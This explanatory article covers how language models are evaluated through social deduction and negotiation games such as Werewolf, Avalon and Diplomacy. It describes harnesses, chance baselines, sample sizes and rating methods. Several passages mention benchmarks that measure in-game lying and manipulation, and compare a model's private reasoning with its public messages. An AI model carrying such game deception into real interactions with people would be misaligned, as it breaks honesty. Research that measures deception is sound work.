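# Multiplayer social deduction and negotiation games as evaluations of language models

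## The games and how language models play them

Social deduction games are party games in which a few players secretly work against the rest, and the rest try to find them out by talking and voting. In negotiation games, players bargain, make promises and break them, each for its own gain, but have no secret loyalties. Since 2023, researchers and companies have had large language models (the systems behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) play both kinds of game, mostly against one another, and have published the results as measures of reasoning, persuasion and deception. The models play entirely in text. A program runs the rules, sends each model the information that player is allowed to have, and collects its replies.

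Most of these are hidden-role games. Each player receives a secret role, which determines their side and goal and sometimes gives them a special power. Members of the minority side usually know each other and have to deceive the majority, most of whom start out knowing only their own role.

### The rules

Werewolf, which Dmitry Davidoff devised in Moscow in 1986 under the name Mafia, alternates between night and day. At night the wolves agree on a player to kill, the Seer learns one player's role, and the Doctor picks one player to protect. If the wolves and the Doctor pick the same player, nobody dies. By day the survivors learn who died, argue, and vote someone out. The village wins when no wolves are left, and the wolves win when they equal the other players in number. A common version for language models has eight players: two wolves, a Seer, a Doctor and four Villagers with no special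 powers. The Seer has a difficult choice, because speaking up helps the village but makes the Seer the obvious next victim.

Avalon has up to five quests, and no player is eliminated during them. For each quest, a leader proposes a team and everybody votes openly on it. The members of an approved team then each secretly play "pass" or "fail", and one "fail" is usually enough for the quest to fail. The evil side wins if three quests fail. If three succeed, an evil player called the Assassin gets one guess at which player is Merlin, the good player who has known from the start who is evil. Evil wins if the guess is correct, and good wins otherwise. Merlin therefore has to steer the others without seeming to know too much.

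Among Us is a 2018 video game set on a spaceship. Crewmates go from room to room completing tasks, while one to three impostors pretend to do the same and try to kill crewmates unseen. A player who finds a body can call a meeting, where players compare accounts of where everyone was and may vote someone out. The crew wins by finishing its tasks or ejecting every impostor. The impostors win if they reduce the crew to their own number or if the crew fails to repair a sabotage in time. Unlike Werewolf, the game has physical evidence, because a crewmate may see a killing. Language models play text versions of the game.

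In Blood on the Clocktower (2022), every player has a different role with its own ability. One evil player is the Demon, who kills at night, and a few minions help the Demon. The good side wins by executing the Demon, and evil wins if the Demon lives until only two players remain. Dead players can still talk and have one vote left. The game is harder than Werewolf because the Storyteller, a neutral referee, may give false information to good players who are "drunk" or "poisoned", so a player who reports something untrue may be lying or honestly mistaken.

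Unlike the other games here, Diplomacy, on sale since 1959, has no secret sides. Each of the seven players controls a European power in 1901 and starts with three armies or fleets (four for Russia). The map has 34 supply centers, and the first power to hold 18 of them wins. Players negotiate, then write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. There are no dice. Each unit has a strength of one, plus one for each unit supporting it, so an army needs at least one supporter to push out an unsupported army. Every player therefore needs allies, but the rules don't require allies to write the orders they promised. The version with free written negotiation is called full-press Diplomacy, and the version without negotiation is called no-press.

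### One turn through a harness

The harness is the program that applies the game's rules and passes text to and from the models. *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest description of one. It is the technical report on a public platform where Google DeepMind and Kaggle, Google's site for machine-learning competitions, match models against each other at chess, poker and Werewolf. Suppose a model playing Werewolf there is the Seer, and on the first night it looked at a player named Nora and learned that she was a wolf.

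The harness stores the game state as an append-only log. Every entry, whether a vote, a message or the use of a power, lists who may see it. Only the Seer can see the finding about Nora, only the wolves can see their choice of victim, and everyone can see the day's speeches. When it is the Seer's turn to speak, the harness builds a prompt from the entries the Seer may see. The prompt begins with the rules, the player's role and the goal. It then gives the current state (who is alive, how earlier votes went, what the Seer has learned) and a chronological record of everything the player has seen, including its own earlier reasoning. It ends with the current task, which here is to write a message to the group.

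The model's reply has a field for private reasoning, which no other player sees, and a field for the public action, which here is the message. In its reasoning, the model might weigh the gain from exposing Nora against the likelihood of dying that night. The harness adds the message to the log, marks it visible to all, and calls the next player, whose prompt now contains an accusation against Nora. Voting works the same way, with a name in place of a message. If one player has the most votes, the harness removes that player and reveals their role to everyone. If there is a tie, nobody is removed. In both cases, the game then returns to the night phase.

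Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues state in the prompt that the goal is for the player's side to win, not for the player to survive. They do this because a Villager can sometimes help the village most by getting killed, and a model that wasn't told the goal might play for its own safety.

Other harnesses run the same loop with more guidance. Clocktower Radio's *How It Works* describes a league for Blood on the Clocktower in which the harness offers each model only legal actions and requires it to set out several possible "worlds" (who might be the Demon, who might be drunk) before it acts. The organisers added the second requirement because models were treating the game as a story to tell rather than a puzzle to solve. Play improved significantly for all models, including those that already reason at length before they answer, so a league's results presumably depend partly on the prompt. The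 league's Storyteller, or referee, is ordinary code and behaves differently from a human. For example, it always gives a wrong number to a drunk or poisoned Empath, whose ability is to count the evil players among its neighbours, while a human Storyteller would sometimes give the right one.

Diplomacy is harder to put into text because the position is a map. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) describes the map unit by unit. For an Italian army in Venice, the prompt lists the neighbouring provinces and who holds them, the nearest foreign units with the path to each, and the nearest supply centers that Italy does not own. The prompt also gives the model its relations with the other powers on a five-step scale from enemy to ally, its private diary, and the past orders of all powers with their outcomes. The model sends its messages first, then its orders in the game's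 standard notation. If a reply is malformed, an order is invalid or the model does not reply within thirty seconds, the harness tries again. If that also fails, the units stay put or the power sends no message. Although the prompt listed every legal move, the game engine still rejected between 6 and 14 percent of orders in the benchmark runs, so some of what looks like timid strategy in such games may be the result of badly written orders.

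### Memory and the order of speaking

A long game produces more talk than early models could read. Light, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *AvalonBench*, reckoned with some 5,000 words of conversation in a five-player game of Avalon, even at two sentences a turn. Their answer was a running summary. At the end of round *t* the model receives its previous summary, the minutes of the round's discussion and the result of the quest, and writes a new summary from them:

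summary(*t*) = model(summary(*t* − 1), minutes(*t*), outcome(*t*))

From then on the model works from the new summary and the current discussion, not the old transcript. If the model leaves an accusation out of its summary in round two, it can't see that accusation in round five unless somebody has repeated it. Votes in Avalon are public, but the summaries in the basic version also omitted how each player had voted on the teams, because the simple bots used as opponents ignored votes too.

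Later harnesses handle memory in different ways. *Werewolf Arena* (Bailis, Friedhoff and Chen, 2024) has each player keep a list of game events and add its own summary of the debate after every round. Clocktower Radio has the models compress the history into a short-term memory of fixed size, then compress that again at the end of each game day. This is partly deliberate, because the game's designers balanced it for people, who forget. Game Arena's harness passes on the whole record and drops the oldest quarter only when the prompt grows too long. These differences probably affect who wins, because the majority side catches liars by comparing what they say now with what they said earlier, and it can only do so if the earlier words are still available.

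The harness also sets the speaking order. In AvalonBench, players spoke in a fixed order that began and ended with the leader. Bailis and colleagues used bidding instead. Before each speech, every player rates how much it wants to speak, from 0 (content to listen) to 4 (someone has addressed me and I must answer). The highest bidder speaks, and ties favor players the last speaker mentioned. Foaster's *Round-robin results, role-conditioned Elo, and early behavior signals*, the report on a six-player Werewolf benchmark with an elected mayor, describes a system in which each player first declares a stance. Players defending themselves speak first, followed by those attacking and then those only analysing. Game Arena holds at most two rounds of speeches a day and changes the starting player each day. It also rotates the voting order, because players vote one after another. Clocktower Radio shuffles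 the order at the start of every phase. The Diplomacy harness needs no speaking order because all the powers send their messages at the same time.

### No answer key

Most tests of language models are fixed sets of questions with known answers. These tests become less useful when the best models score too close to the top to be told apart, and when the questions leak into the training data for later models. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues give both problems as reasons for using games. Games also don't need a human or machine judge, which may favor long answers, because the rules determine who won.

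The rules do not determine whether an individual move was good. A wolf that votes to expel its own partner may have blundered, or may have gained the trust that wins the game two days later. A villager that has correctly worked out who the wolves are may vote for somebody else to avoid drawing attention. An evaluator who wants to grade individual decisions therefore needs some further standard, which will be open to dispute.

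The difficulty of a game depends on the other players, while the difficulty of a question set is fixed. When models get better, so do their opponents, so games do not saturate as question sets do. A score is also meaningful only relative to the opponents, because 70 percent against last year's models is a different achievement from 70 percent against this year's.

Team victories make it hard to credit individual players. When the village wins an eight-player game of Werewolf, all six players on its side are recorded with the same win, though one may have voted for the wrong suspect every day and another may have been killed on the first night before it had spoken. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues list the fair division of credit in such games among the open questions. Diplomacy largely avoids this problem because each power has its own result, though an ally's mistakes can still ruin a well-played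 position.

### Who fills the seats

A seat is a player's position in the speaking order or, in Diplomacy, the country it plays. A win can be evidence of different things depending on how the organiser fills the seats.

In a team match, copies of one model fill one side and copies of another fill the other. In Foaster's benchmark, for example, when GPT-5 plays Grok 4, one model holds both wolf seats and the other holds all four village seats, and they split the roles evenly over ten games. Clocktower Radio pairs every game with a mirror game, in which the role assignments stay the same and the two models swap sides. Team matches make it easy to attribute a win, because everyone on the winning side is the same model, but they don't test how well a model cooperates with different models.

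At a mixed table, different models play in the same game and may be teammates. In Game Arena's rated Werewolf games, a Gemini model and a Claude model can be the two wolves while GPT and Grok models are among the villagers. *AI Diplomacy*, a contest that the media company Every streamed in June 2025, drew on eighteen models, with seven playing at a time, one per country. Duffy and colleagues used a less mixed table for their benchmark. The model under test always played France, and copies of one small model, Devstral-Small, played the other six powers.

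Self-play, in which one model holds every seat, is useful for testing rules, though it cannot show that one model is better than another. Before settling on their version of Werewolf, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro Preview play all eight seats in 500 games under each of four sets of rules, and measured how often the village won.

### From rule-based bots to public leagues

In AvalonBench, an early benchmark from October 2023, Light and colleagues tested models against bots that followed fixed rules, rather than against each other. The good-side bot lists every possible arrangement of good and evil players and crosses out those that the quests rule out. With five players, two of them evil, there are ten arrangements, and if a two-player quest fails, the bot crosses out the three in which both members are good. GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, won 22.2 percent of its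 games on the good side, compared with 38.2 percent for the bot in the same position. On the evil side, the model won 66.7 percent and the bot 61.8 percent. The bots ignored everything players said, so the model's poor result on the good side is evidence of weak deduction, and its better result on the evil side can hardly be evidence of skilful lying.

In July 2024, Bailis and colleagues had Gemini and GPT models play Werewolf against each other, with no bots in the game. Public contests followed. Every began streaming Diplomacy games in June 2025. Google opened Game Arena with chess that August and, in *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence*, promised an "ever-evolving benchmark" with more games to come. At NeurIPS 2025, a large machine-learning conference, teams entered their own agents in a live competition, and *MINDGAMES* (2026) gives the final rankings. Google added Werewolf and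 poker to Game Arena on February 2, 2026.

### What the organisers want to measure

*Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), a product manager's announcement, gives Google DeepMind's reasons for adding Werewolf. The first is that the real world, unlike chess, involves incomplete information. According to the announcement, Werewolf tests the "soft skills" that an AI assistant will need to work with people and other AI agents, namely communication, negotiation and coping with ambiguity. The second reason is safety, since a model plays both roles and can be tested on how well it detects manipulation and how well it deceives, in a setting where nobody gets hurt.

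These purposes conflict somewhat. A high score is a recommendation to someone choosing an assistant, but a high score in the wolf's role is closer to a warning for someone worried about deception. An overall rating that combines the roles does not show how much of the score came from playing the wolf.

Foaster aims to measure what it calls "social intelligence", which covers forming alliances, adapting under uncertainty, manipulating others and resisting manipulation. It pairs each public message with the model's private thoughts so that readers can compare what the model says with what it plans. Duffy and colleagues want a test of strategy and negotiation over many turns that no model can pass from memory. Every asked whether models built to be faithful assistants would keep their word while competing or lie to win. Its question is about what a model tends to do, whereas most of the other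 organisers ask what a model is able to do. A model that never breaks an alliance may be honest, or it may have failed to notice that a betrayal would have won the game.

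## What the rules, the role and chance decide before skill counts

A model that wins 40 percent of its Werewolf games as the village may have played very well or rather badly, depending on how often the village would win under the same rules by voting at random. The rules determine this random-play baseline, and small changes to them shift it a lot.

### The random-play baseline

Take Werewolf without special roles, starting with a night kill, with one player voted out every day and a win for the wolves at equal numbers. If everybody votes at random, every living player is equally likely to go. Let V(*n*, *w*) be the village's chance of winning at the start of a day with *n* players alive, *w* of them wolves. The rules fix the end points: V(*n*, 0) = 1, and V(*n*, *w*) = 0 once *n* ≤ 2*w*. In every other position the vote hits a wolf with probability *w*/*n* and a villager otherwise, and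 the following night costs the village one more player. So

V(*n*, *w*) = (*w*/*n*) × V(*n* − 2, *w* − 1) + ((*n* − *w*)/*n*) × V(*n* − 2, *w*)

With two wolves among six players, the first night leaves five. If the village then votes out a villager, two wolves remain against two villagers, and the wolves win. The village must therefore vote out a wolf on the first day, which a random vote does with probability 2/5. The next night leaves three players, one of them a wolf, and the village must vote out that wolf, with probability 1/3. The village's chance of winning is V(5, 2) = 2/5 × 1/3 = 2/15, or about 13 percent.

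With two wolves among eight players, seven are alive on the first day, and the village can still win after one mistaken vote. If the first vote hits a wolf (probability 2/7), five players remain the next day, one of them a wolf. The village then wins immediately with probability 1/5, or misses and has a 1/3 chance on the final vote, so V(5, 1) = 1/5 + 4/5 × 1/3 = 7/15. If the first vote misses (probability 5/7), the village is in the position already worked out, where it wins with probability 2/15. Its overall chance of winning is V(7, 2) = 2/7 × 7/15 + 5/7 × 2/15 = 8/35, about 23 percent.

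*A mathematical model of the Mafia game* (Migdał, 2010) gives this recursion with a slightly different end rule and proves that, oddly, adding one villager can lower the village's chance of winning. With nine players and two wolves, the first day starts with eight alive, and V(8, 2) is 5/32, or 16 percent. The ninth player makes each vote less likely to hit a wolf without allowing the village another mistake.

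The voting rule matters even more than the head count. Bailis and colleagues simulated 100,000 games in which eight players, two of them wolves, voted at random without discussion, and the village won 1.2 percent of them. Their game exiles a player only if more than half of the votes agree. Random votes rarely do, so on most days nobody is exiled, while the wolves kill every night. *WOLF* (2025), a later benchmark of lying in Werewolf, has the same eight roles and the same majority rule. A village that wins 23 percent of its games has done far better than chance under this rule, but only as well as chance if the rules exile someone every day.

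Rules also shift results when the players are capable and free to talk. In the self-play trials that Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran to choose their rules, the village won 73.4 percent of games under the standard rules and 56.7 percent after they changed several of them, including the speaking order, the voting order and the treatment of ties. The same model played both sides, so a difference in skill between them does not explain the drop of about 17 points.

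### What a Seer, a Doctor or a Witch adds

The Seer helps the village even without finding a wolf. If seven players are alive, two of them wolves, and the village believes a Seer who has cleared one villager, it can leave the Seer and that villager out of the vote. A random choice among the other five hits a wolf 40 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent among all seven. Wang (2024), in *Optimal Strategy in Werewolf Game*, estimated the Seer's effect over whole games. With five villagers and a Seer against two wolves, the village wins 47 percent of games if the Seer reveals everything in the second round, about twice the 23 percent it wins without a Seer.

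Wang's figure of 47 percent assumes that nobody else may claim to be the Seer, so the village can trust the claim. In ordinary play, a wolf may make the same claim, and the village has to decide whom to believe. Bailis and colleagues give 100 percent for a Seer whom the village always believes, but their own pseudocode cannot produce that number, because it lets the wolves kill the Seer on the first night in 7 games out of 48, and a village without its Seer almost never wins.

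A Doctor's protection helps little if the village keeps voting at random. In the eight-player game, one successful save on the first night leaves eight players alive instead of seven and lowers the village's chance of winning from 23 percent to 16, for the same reason that adding a ninth player lowered it. In a nine-player game, the same save raises the chance from 16 percent to 30. A village that is allowed to skip a vote can avoid the harm. *How to Defeat a Mafia (of Size 1)* (Brand, 2026) proves that against a single wolf, with no special roles, skipping the first vote is the best play whenever the number of players is even. *Probability of Mafia Coming Out on Top* (Lawrence, 2026), a student paper, simulated larger groups and also found that protection helped little. Against two mafia members, the village needed 24 civilians for an even chance of winning without special roles, and 14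 with a detective whom the others believed half the time. Adding a healer who protected players at random left the number at 14.

The Witch, a role common in Chinese versions of Werewolf, can save one victim and poison one player per game. Suppose the Witch survives the first night of an eight-player game and poisons one of the other six players at random. The village's chance of winning drops from 23 percent to 18 percent. If the Witch knows who one of the wolves is and poisons that player, the chance instead rises to 37.5 percent.

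These roles mostly give their players knowledge. If nobody dies in the night, the Doctor knows that the wolves attacked the protected player, who therefore isn't a wolf. The Witch learns each night whom the wolves have attacked. This knowledge helps the village only if the player can use it or get others to believe it. Among people, such roles can make the game almost exactly fair. In *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) counted 18,847 human games with nine players and special roles, and the good side won 49.3 percent. The same roles may not be fair among models, because the balance depends on how well the players use what they know.

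### What perfect players would gain by talking

In the game without special roles, random play is a reasonable yardstick because good players can't easily beat it. Braverman, Etesami and Mossel (2008) showed this in their paper *Mafia*, with an argument from each side.

The citizens can guarantee a random elimination for as long as they are the majority. All players announce a number at the same moment, and the remainder after dividing the sum by the number of players determines who is eliminated. The result is random if at least one player chooses their number at random, and the citizens have enough votes to carry it out. The mafia can prevent the citizens from doing any better by behaving exactly as citizens would under whatever system of questions and tests the citizens adopt. Migdał adds the condition that players don't give themselves away involuntarily, for example by blushing when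 accused.

In simulations of such play by Braverman and colleagues, each side had an even chance of winning when the mafia numbered about 0.643√*R* in a population of *R*, which is six or seven among 100 players and 64 among 10,000. A mafia this small can compete because only citizens die at night, so its share of the players keeps growing. If *M* is the number of mafia members, the quantity *M*(*M* − 1)/*R* has the same expected value from each day to the next. With 100 mafia members among 10,000 players, it is about 1. It should still be about 1 when 100 players are left, which requires roughly ten mafia members, so their share has grown from 1 percent to 10 percent. Yao (2008), in *A Theoretical Study of Mafia Games*, proved a more general rule that Braverman and colleagues had conjectured. If the uninformed side acts in only a fraction α of the rounds, the game is balanced when the size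 of the informed group is of order *R* to the power α. In Mafia the citizens act only by day, so α is one half, which gives the square root.

The citizens' lottery needs everybody to announce a number at once, but in most games players speak in turn, so whoever speaks last can choose the outcome. *Vote-Left* (Knight, 2026) addresses this problem for *The Traitors*, a television show in which a few Traitors murder by night and the other players, the Faithful, try to banish them by day. If the Faithful vote at random, the Traitors can all vote for one victim and nobody can tell their votes from the rest. With two Traitors among seven players, the same position as the first day of eight-player Werewolf, this cuts the Faithful's chance of winning from 23 percent to 10 percent.

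To counter collusion by the Traitors, Knight proposes that each player vote for the next surviving player in an agreed order, such as alphabetically by first name. Every player then receives exactly one vote, and the show's tie-break picks one of them by chance. The banishment is still random, but the others can see who votes differently and vote that player out on the following days. This threat stops working near the end, when the Traitors may win before they can be punished, so the Faithful should go back to random votes once the number of players is down to twice the number of Traitors plus two. With 22 players and three Traitors, the Faithful win 24.8 percent of games if the Traitors never collude, 5.5 percent if they collude against random votes, and 22.4 percent under this scheme.

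Knight assumes that each player wants to survive as well as win, as on the television show. In benchmarks where only the side's result counts, a wolf could give itself up to help its partner, but Knight calculates that this seldom helps and raises the Traitors' chance of winning by at most 1.9 percentage points. On television, the Traitors have won 54 of the 89 seasons with a clear winner, or 61 percent. If chance alone decided, they would win between 62.5 and 86.4 percent of the time, depending on how many Traitors and Faithful start the game. The Faithful therefore probably benefit from their discussions, though the calculation leaves out some of the show's rules, such as the recruitment of new Traitors.

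This changes when a player in the majority has real information. Braverman and colleagues proved that with a single detective, the mafia must be a fixed share of the population, whatever its size, to have a fair chance. In their strategy, the detective's most useful discovery is which players are innocent. After enough nights, the detective sends each cleared citizen an encrypted list of all of them, then asks the town to vote the detective out. The elimination reveals the detective's role, which proves that the list is genuine. The cleared citizens can then coordinate their votes as the mafia does.

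Brand found the best possible play for one mafioso against a town with one Detective. Players submit messages through a cryptographic procedure that publishes them all without showing who sent which. The Detective's message contains a hidden list of the other players in random order, which the town can unlock only one name at a time. The town eliminates players from the front of the list while the Detective investigates from the back, so the town never votes out the Detective or anyone already cleared. If the mafioso also claims to be the Detective, the town has only two suspects, and with five or more players it can vote out both. When the number of players, *n*, is large and odd, the mafioso's chance of winning is about 1/*n*, a pattern Brand computed but has not proved. With 101 players that is about 1 percent, compared with 12 percent without a Detective.

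A test of persuasion therefore needs special roles that give players information. Without them, perfect players could skip the debate, eliminate players at random, and win just as often. The win rate then measures how far the players fall short of perfect play. A village that wins half its games, when chance would give it 23 percent, may be good at spotting liars, or the wolves may have given themselves away. If next year's models are better at imitating villagers, the village's win rate will fall toward the baseline even though the villagers play as well as before.

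A Seer has true information to share, and another player has a reason to deny it. *Deceive, Detect, and Disclose* (Costa and Vicente, 2025) reduces the game to that contest. In its four-player version, the mafioso always kills a villager on the only night, and the detective always investigates the mafioso. The detective then knows everyone's role, the mafioso must deny the accusation, and the remaining villager, who knows nothing, has the deciding vote. A villager who votes at random is right half the time. Among the ten models tested, Grok 3 Mini was right in 85.7 percent of its games as the villager, while Claude Sonnet 4, a larger model, was right in 50.6 percent, close to chance. Both models date from 2025, so the ranking is dated, but the baseline of exactly one half makes the results easy to interpret.

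### How many games it takes

Even with the right baseline, a short series of games says little. If a side's true win rate is *p*, the rate observed over *n* independent games will usually (95 times in 100) lie within

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of it. At an even win rate the margin is ±31 percentage points after 10 games, ±13 after 60 and ±5 after 386. Halving the margin takes four times as many games. When two models each have their own 60 games, the margin on the *difference* between them is wider still, about ±18 points.

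Ten games per pair is a common size for these tournaments. When two identical models play ten even games, one of them wins by 7 to 3 or more about a third of the time. Bailis and colleagues played ten games per pair, five in each role, and acknowledge that this may be too few for statistically robust results. Simulations without language models can also have too few games. The blog post *Simulating Werewolf* concludes from about 50 random games per setting that the Witch's one save hardly changes the odds, but 50 games leave a margin of ±14 points, enough to hide a sizeable effect. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues ran 500 games for each set of rules, which gives a margin of about ±4 points. Their overall drop from 73.4 to 56.7 percent is well outside that margin, but the last step, from 60.6 percent with a fixed speaking and voting order to 56.7 with a rotating one, could easily be chance.

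It is much harder to measure one player among many. Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether model A is a better villager than model B, and puts each in turn into one seat of a village whose other five seats stay the same. One villager in six has limited influence, so say the swap moves the village's win rate from 50 percent to 54. The evaluator wants an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5 percent risk of reporting one that doesn't. The number of games needed with each model is then

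(1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² = 7.84 × 0.5/0.04² = 2,450

where *d* is the difference in win rates. That makes 4,900 games altogether, for one comparison in one role.

If A took all six village seats and the six effects simply added up to 24 points, about 68 games with each model would be enough, because the number of games needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference. The main practical advantage of team matches is that they need fewer games, but they measure A only alongside copies of itself.

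All six members of a village team win or lose together, so 100 games yield 100 independent outcomes for the village side, not 600. An evaluator who counts each player's result as a separate observation will calculate margins of error less than half as wide as they should be.

### Mirror games, balanced schedules and shared seeds

Playing more games reduces random error, but it doesn't remove an advantage that one model has in every game. Such advantages can be larger than the four points in the example above. Over 14,000 games, Costa and Vicente found that detectives who spoke last had a win rate 7.1 points higher than detectives overall. For mafiosos who spoke last, the difference was 6.0 points. Even the players' names had a small effect, with players called Bob winning 2.2 points more often than those called Diana.

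Mirror games remove the advantage of being dealt the stronger side more often. Two equally good models, A and B, might play ten games of a version of Werewolf that the village wins 80 percent of the time. If A happens to get the village in seven of them, it can expect to win 6.2 games and will look like the better model. With mirror games, each model gets the village five times and can expect five wins. Mirroring also makes the result more precise when the sides are very unequal. In this example, it narrows the margin of error after 100 games from ±10 points to ±8, because luck in getting the stronger side no longer affects the result. If the repeat also keeps the same special roles in play, as in Clocktower Radio's league, a lucky set of roles helps both models equally.

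In such a lopsided game, most mirrored pairs will end with one win for each model, which gives little evidence about which is better. A combined score can also hide differences in skill between roles, since a model that is excellent as a wolf and poor as a villager gets an average score.

When a table mixes several models, the organiser can't balance the games by swapping whole sides, and instead needs a schedule in which every model gets each role and seat as often as the others do. For eight models in the usual eight-player game, a simple rotation takes eight games. Each model moves one place along the list of roles every game, so it plays a wolf twice, the Seer once, the Doctor once and a Villager four times. But the two wolf roles stay next to each other on the list, so each model only ever has two different partners as a wolf. Giving every pair of models one game as the wolves takes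 28 games, and covering every possible deal of the roles takes 840, even without varying the speaking order. In practice, organisers balance what matters most and assign the rest at random, which evens things out only on average and over many games. In Diplomacy, balancing likewise means rotating the models through the seven countries, which are not equally strong.

Evaluators can give two models the same random seeds so that neither leads because it got easier deals. A harness makes its random choices (who gets which role, who speaks first, how a tie breaks) with a generator that produces the same sequence whenever it starts from the same number, called the seed. If the evaluator runs A's 2,450 games and B's 2,450 games from the same list of seeds, both models get the same deals. Duplicate bridge does the same with hands of cards. Sharing seeds also reduces the number of games needed, by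 an amount that depends on how strongly the results of paired games correlate. With a correlation of 0.2, each model needs 1,960 games instead of 2,450.

In conversation games that correlation is probably low. A and B will say different things in their first speeches, the other players will answer differently, and by the second day the two games may have different players alive and different suspects. Even the same model may reply differently to the same prompt. A shared seed fixes the deal, but the conversation still varies by chance, and only playing more games averages that out.

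## How game results are turned into ratings

The organiser has a record of who held which role in each game and which side won. Most readers want one number per model, and the obvious one is its win rate. Win rate depends on the model's skill, the roles it was given and the other players in its games.

### Average win rates

A model's overall score depends on how often it plays each role. Suppose a model wins 80 percent of its games as a wolf and 20 percent as a villager. On a balanced schedule, where it plays each role in half its games, it scores 50 percent. If the organiser deals the roles at random at a table with two wolves among six players, the model plays wolf in a third of its games and scores 1/3 × 80 + 2/3 × 20 = 40 percent. With two wolves among eight players, it scores 35 percent. A rival that wins 45 percent of its games in either role scores lower than this model on the balanced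 schedule but higher at both random tables. Both schedules are legitimate, because a random deal measures how often a model wins from a random seat, while a balanced schedule gives deceiving and detecting equal weight.

The choice of opponents can also change the ranking. Suppose models A and B play the same three opponents equally often, two of them strong and one weak. A wins 60 percent of its games against each strong opponent and 70 percent against the weak one, averaging 63.3 percent. B wins 45 percent against each strong opponent and 95 percent against the weak one, averaging 61.7 percent. The organiser then adds a second weak model, nearly identical to the first. A's average rises to 65 percent and B's to 70 percent, so B now leads, although neither model has changed. Foaster cautions that last place in its table means last only among the seven models it tested.

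### Elo and Bradley–Terry

Elo ratings correct for the strength of the opponents. Arpad Elo, a Hungarian-American physicist and chess master, devised them for chess. If A's rating is *d* points above B's, then

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A gap of 100 points means an expected win rate of 64 percent, 200 points means 76 percent, and 430 points about 92 percent. Only the gaps matter, since adding 500 points to every rating changes no prediction. After each game, both players' ratings move:

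new rating = old rating + *K* × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and *K* scales the rating change. With *K* = 20, a player rated 200 points above its opponent gains about 5 points for winning and drops about 15 for losing.

As *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) points out, Elo treats skill as constant between games and does not track how uncertain a rating is. Constant skill is a better assumption for a fixed version of a language model than for a person, who may improve or tire. But Elo's updates still give recent games more weight. If models A and B start with equal ratings and play ten games with *K* = 32, and A wins the first five and loses the last five, A ends up 50 points below B.

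The Bradley–Terry method avoids this by fitting all the games at once. Each model has a positive strength π, and

P(A beats B) = π(A)/(π(A) + π(B))

The evaluator finds the strengths, π, that make the actual results most probable. Defining ratings as 400 × log₁₀ π gives the same formula for win probability as Elo, but the order of the games no longer affects the ratings.

Both methods assume that a single number per model is enough to predict every pairing. In particular, they assume that odds multiply. If A beats B three times out of four (odds of 3 to 1) and B beats C equally often, A must beat C at odds of 9 to 1, or 90 percent of the time. A model with one peculiar weakness, such as believing anyone who claims to be the Seer, breaks this rule because it does worse against opponents that exploit the weakness than against the rest.

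A Bradley–Terry fit also has no finite answer for a model that has won every game, since a higher rating always fits its record better. Evaluators therefore often add a penalty that pulls ratings together, and its strength can determine how large the gaps look. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), a benchmark with several games, is an extreme example. The gap between its highest and lowest leaderboard ratings is between 317 and 1,648 points, depending on the game. A second fit, used to profile the models' skills, has such a strong penalty that this gap is only 0.6 to 9.9 points, but the order of the models is nearly the same (a rank correlation of 0.93 to 0.98). A gap of 430 points therefore means a 92 percent win rate only if the penalty is weak.

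### A rating for each role

Neither formula includes the roles. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues therefore object to using Elo for Werewolf, because it mixes a model's skill with the base win rates of the roles it happened to get. The obvious remedy is to give each model two ratings, *W* as a wolf and *V* as a villager:

P(A's wolves beat B's village) = 1/(1 + 10^(−(*W*(A) − *V*(B) + *h*)/400))

Here *h* is the advantage the rules give the wolves, like the advantage of moving first in chess. Foaster publishes a separate Elo for each role, so readers can see whether a model ranks where it does because it lies well or because it judges other players well.

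A model's wolf and villager ratings are not on a common scale, though, because adding 100 points to every wolf rating and subtracting 100 from *h* leaves all predictions unchanged. A model rated 1,600 as a wolf and 1,500 as a villager is not necessarily better as a wolf. The gap between them is meaningful only relative to other models, for example if a model is 80 points above the average wolf and 40 below the average villager. Each rating is also based on fewer games than the combined rating, so it is less certain.

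### TrueSkill and teams of different models

In a team match, each side is a single model and a two-player formula will do. At a mixed table, the evaluator has to divide one result among several models. Microsoft's TrueSkill does this by estimating each player's skill as a normal distribution, with a mean μ and an uncertainty σ. A further term, β, stands for what *Adapting Skill Ratings to Luck-Based Hidden-Information Games* (2025) describes as random variation in performance within games. A team's strength is the sum of its members' strengths, and the better total on the day wins:

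P(team 1 wins) = Φ((sum of μ in team 1 − sum of μ in team 2)/√(sum of all σ² + *n*β²))

where *n* is the number of players in the game and Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. After a game, the means move further the more surprising the result was, and players with a large σ move most. If an established model and a newcomer lose together, the newcomer takes most of the blame. The *MINDGAMES* competition used TrueSkill with the standard starting values, μ = 25 and σ = 25/3.

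Adding up players' strengths is reasonable for two football teams of eleven, but it can greatly overestimate the larger side when six villagers face two wolves. If all eight players are new, each starts at 25, so the totals are 150 and 50, and with the usual β of 25/6 the formula gives the village a 99.99 percent chance of winning. Suppose the village wins only half the time. Its wins barely change the ratings because they are expected, while each loss lowers six players' means and raises two. Over many games, the players' means fall on average toward zero, where the two totals are equal, and a newcomer who enters at 25 is then rated far above everyone else. An evaluator can avoid this by averaging the members' skills instead of adding them, or by including a fixed advantage for each side. OpenSkill, a free alternative to TrueSkill, accepts sides of unequal size, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and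 colleagues apply their objection about base win rates to it as well.

A Werewolf village's strength is hardly the sum of its players' skills. An excellent Seer can do little if the other players don't believe it. With three players left, one gullible villager can lose a game that the other villager had nearly won. Team video games have the same problem. For *League of Legends*, *PandaSkill* (De Bois, Parmentier and colleagues, 2025) proposes scoring each player from individual statistics, with a separate model for each in-game role, and then updating the ratings as if the players had competed individually. To do the same for Werewolf, evaluators would first have to agree on which statistics show good play.

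### Finishing orders and Plackett–Luce

A game of Diplomacy can end with seven players in order, from most supply centers to first eliminated. The Plackett–Luce method extends Bradley–Terry to such results. It picks the winner with probability proportional to strength, then the runner-up from those who remain, and so on:

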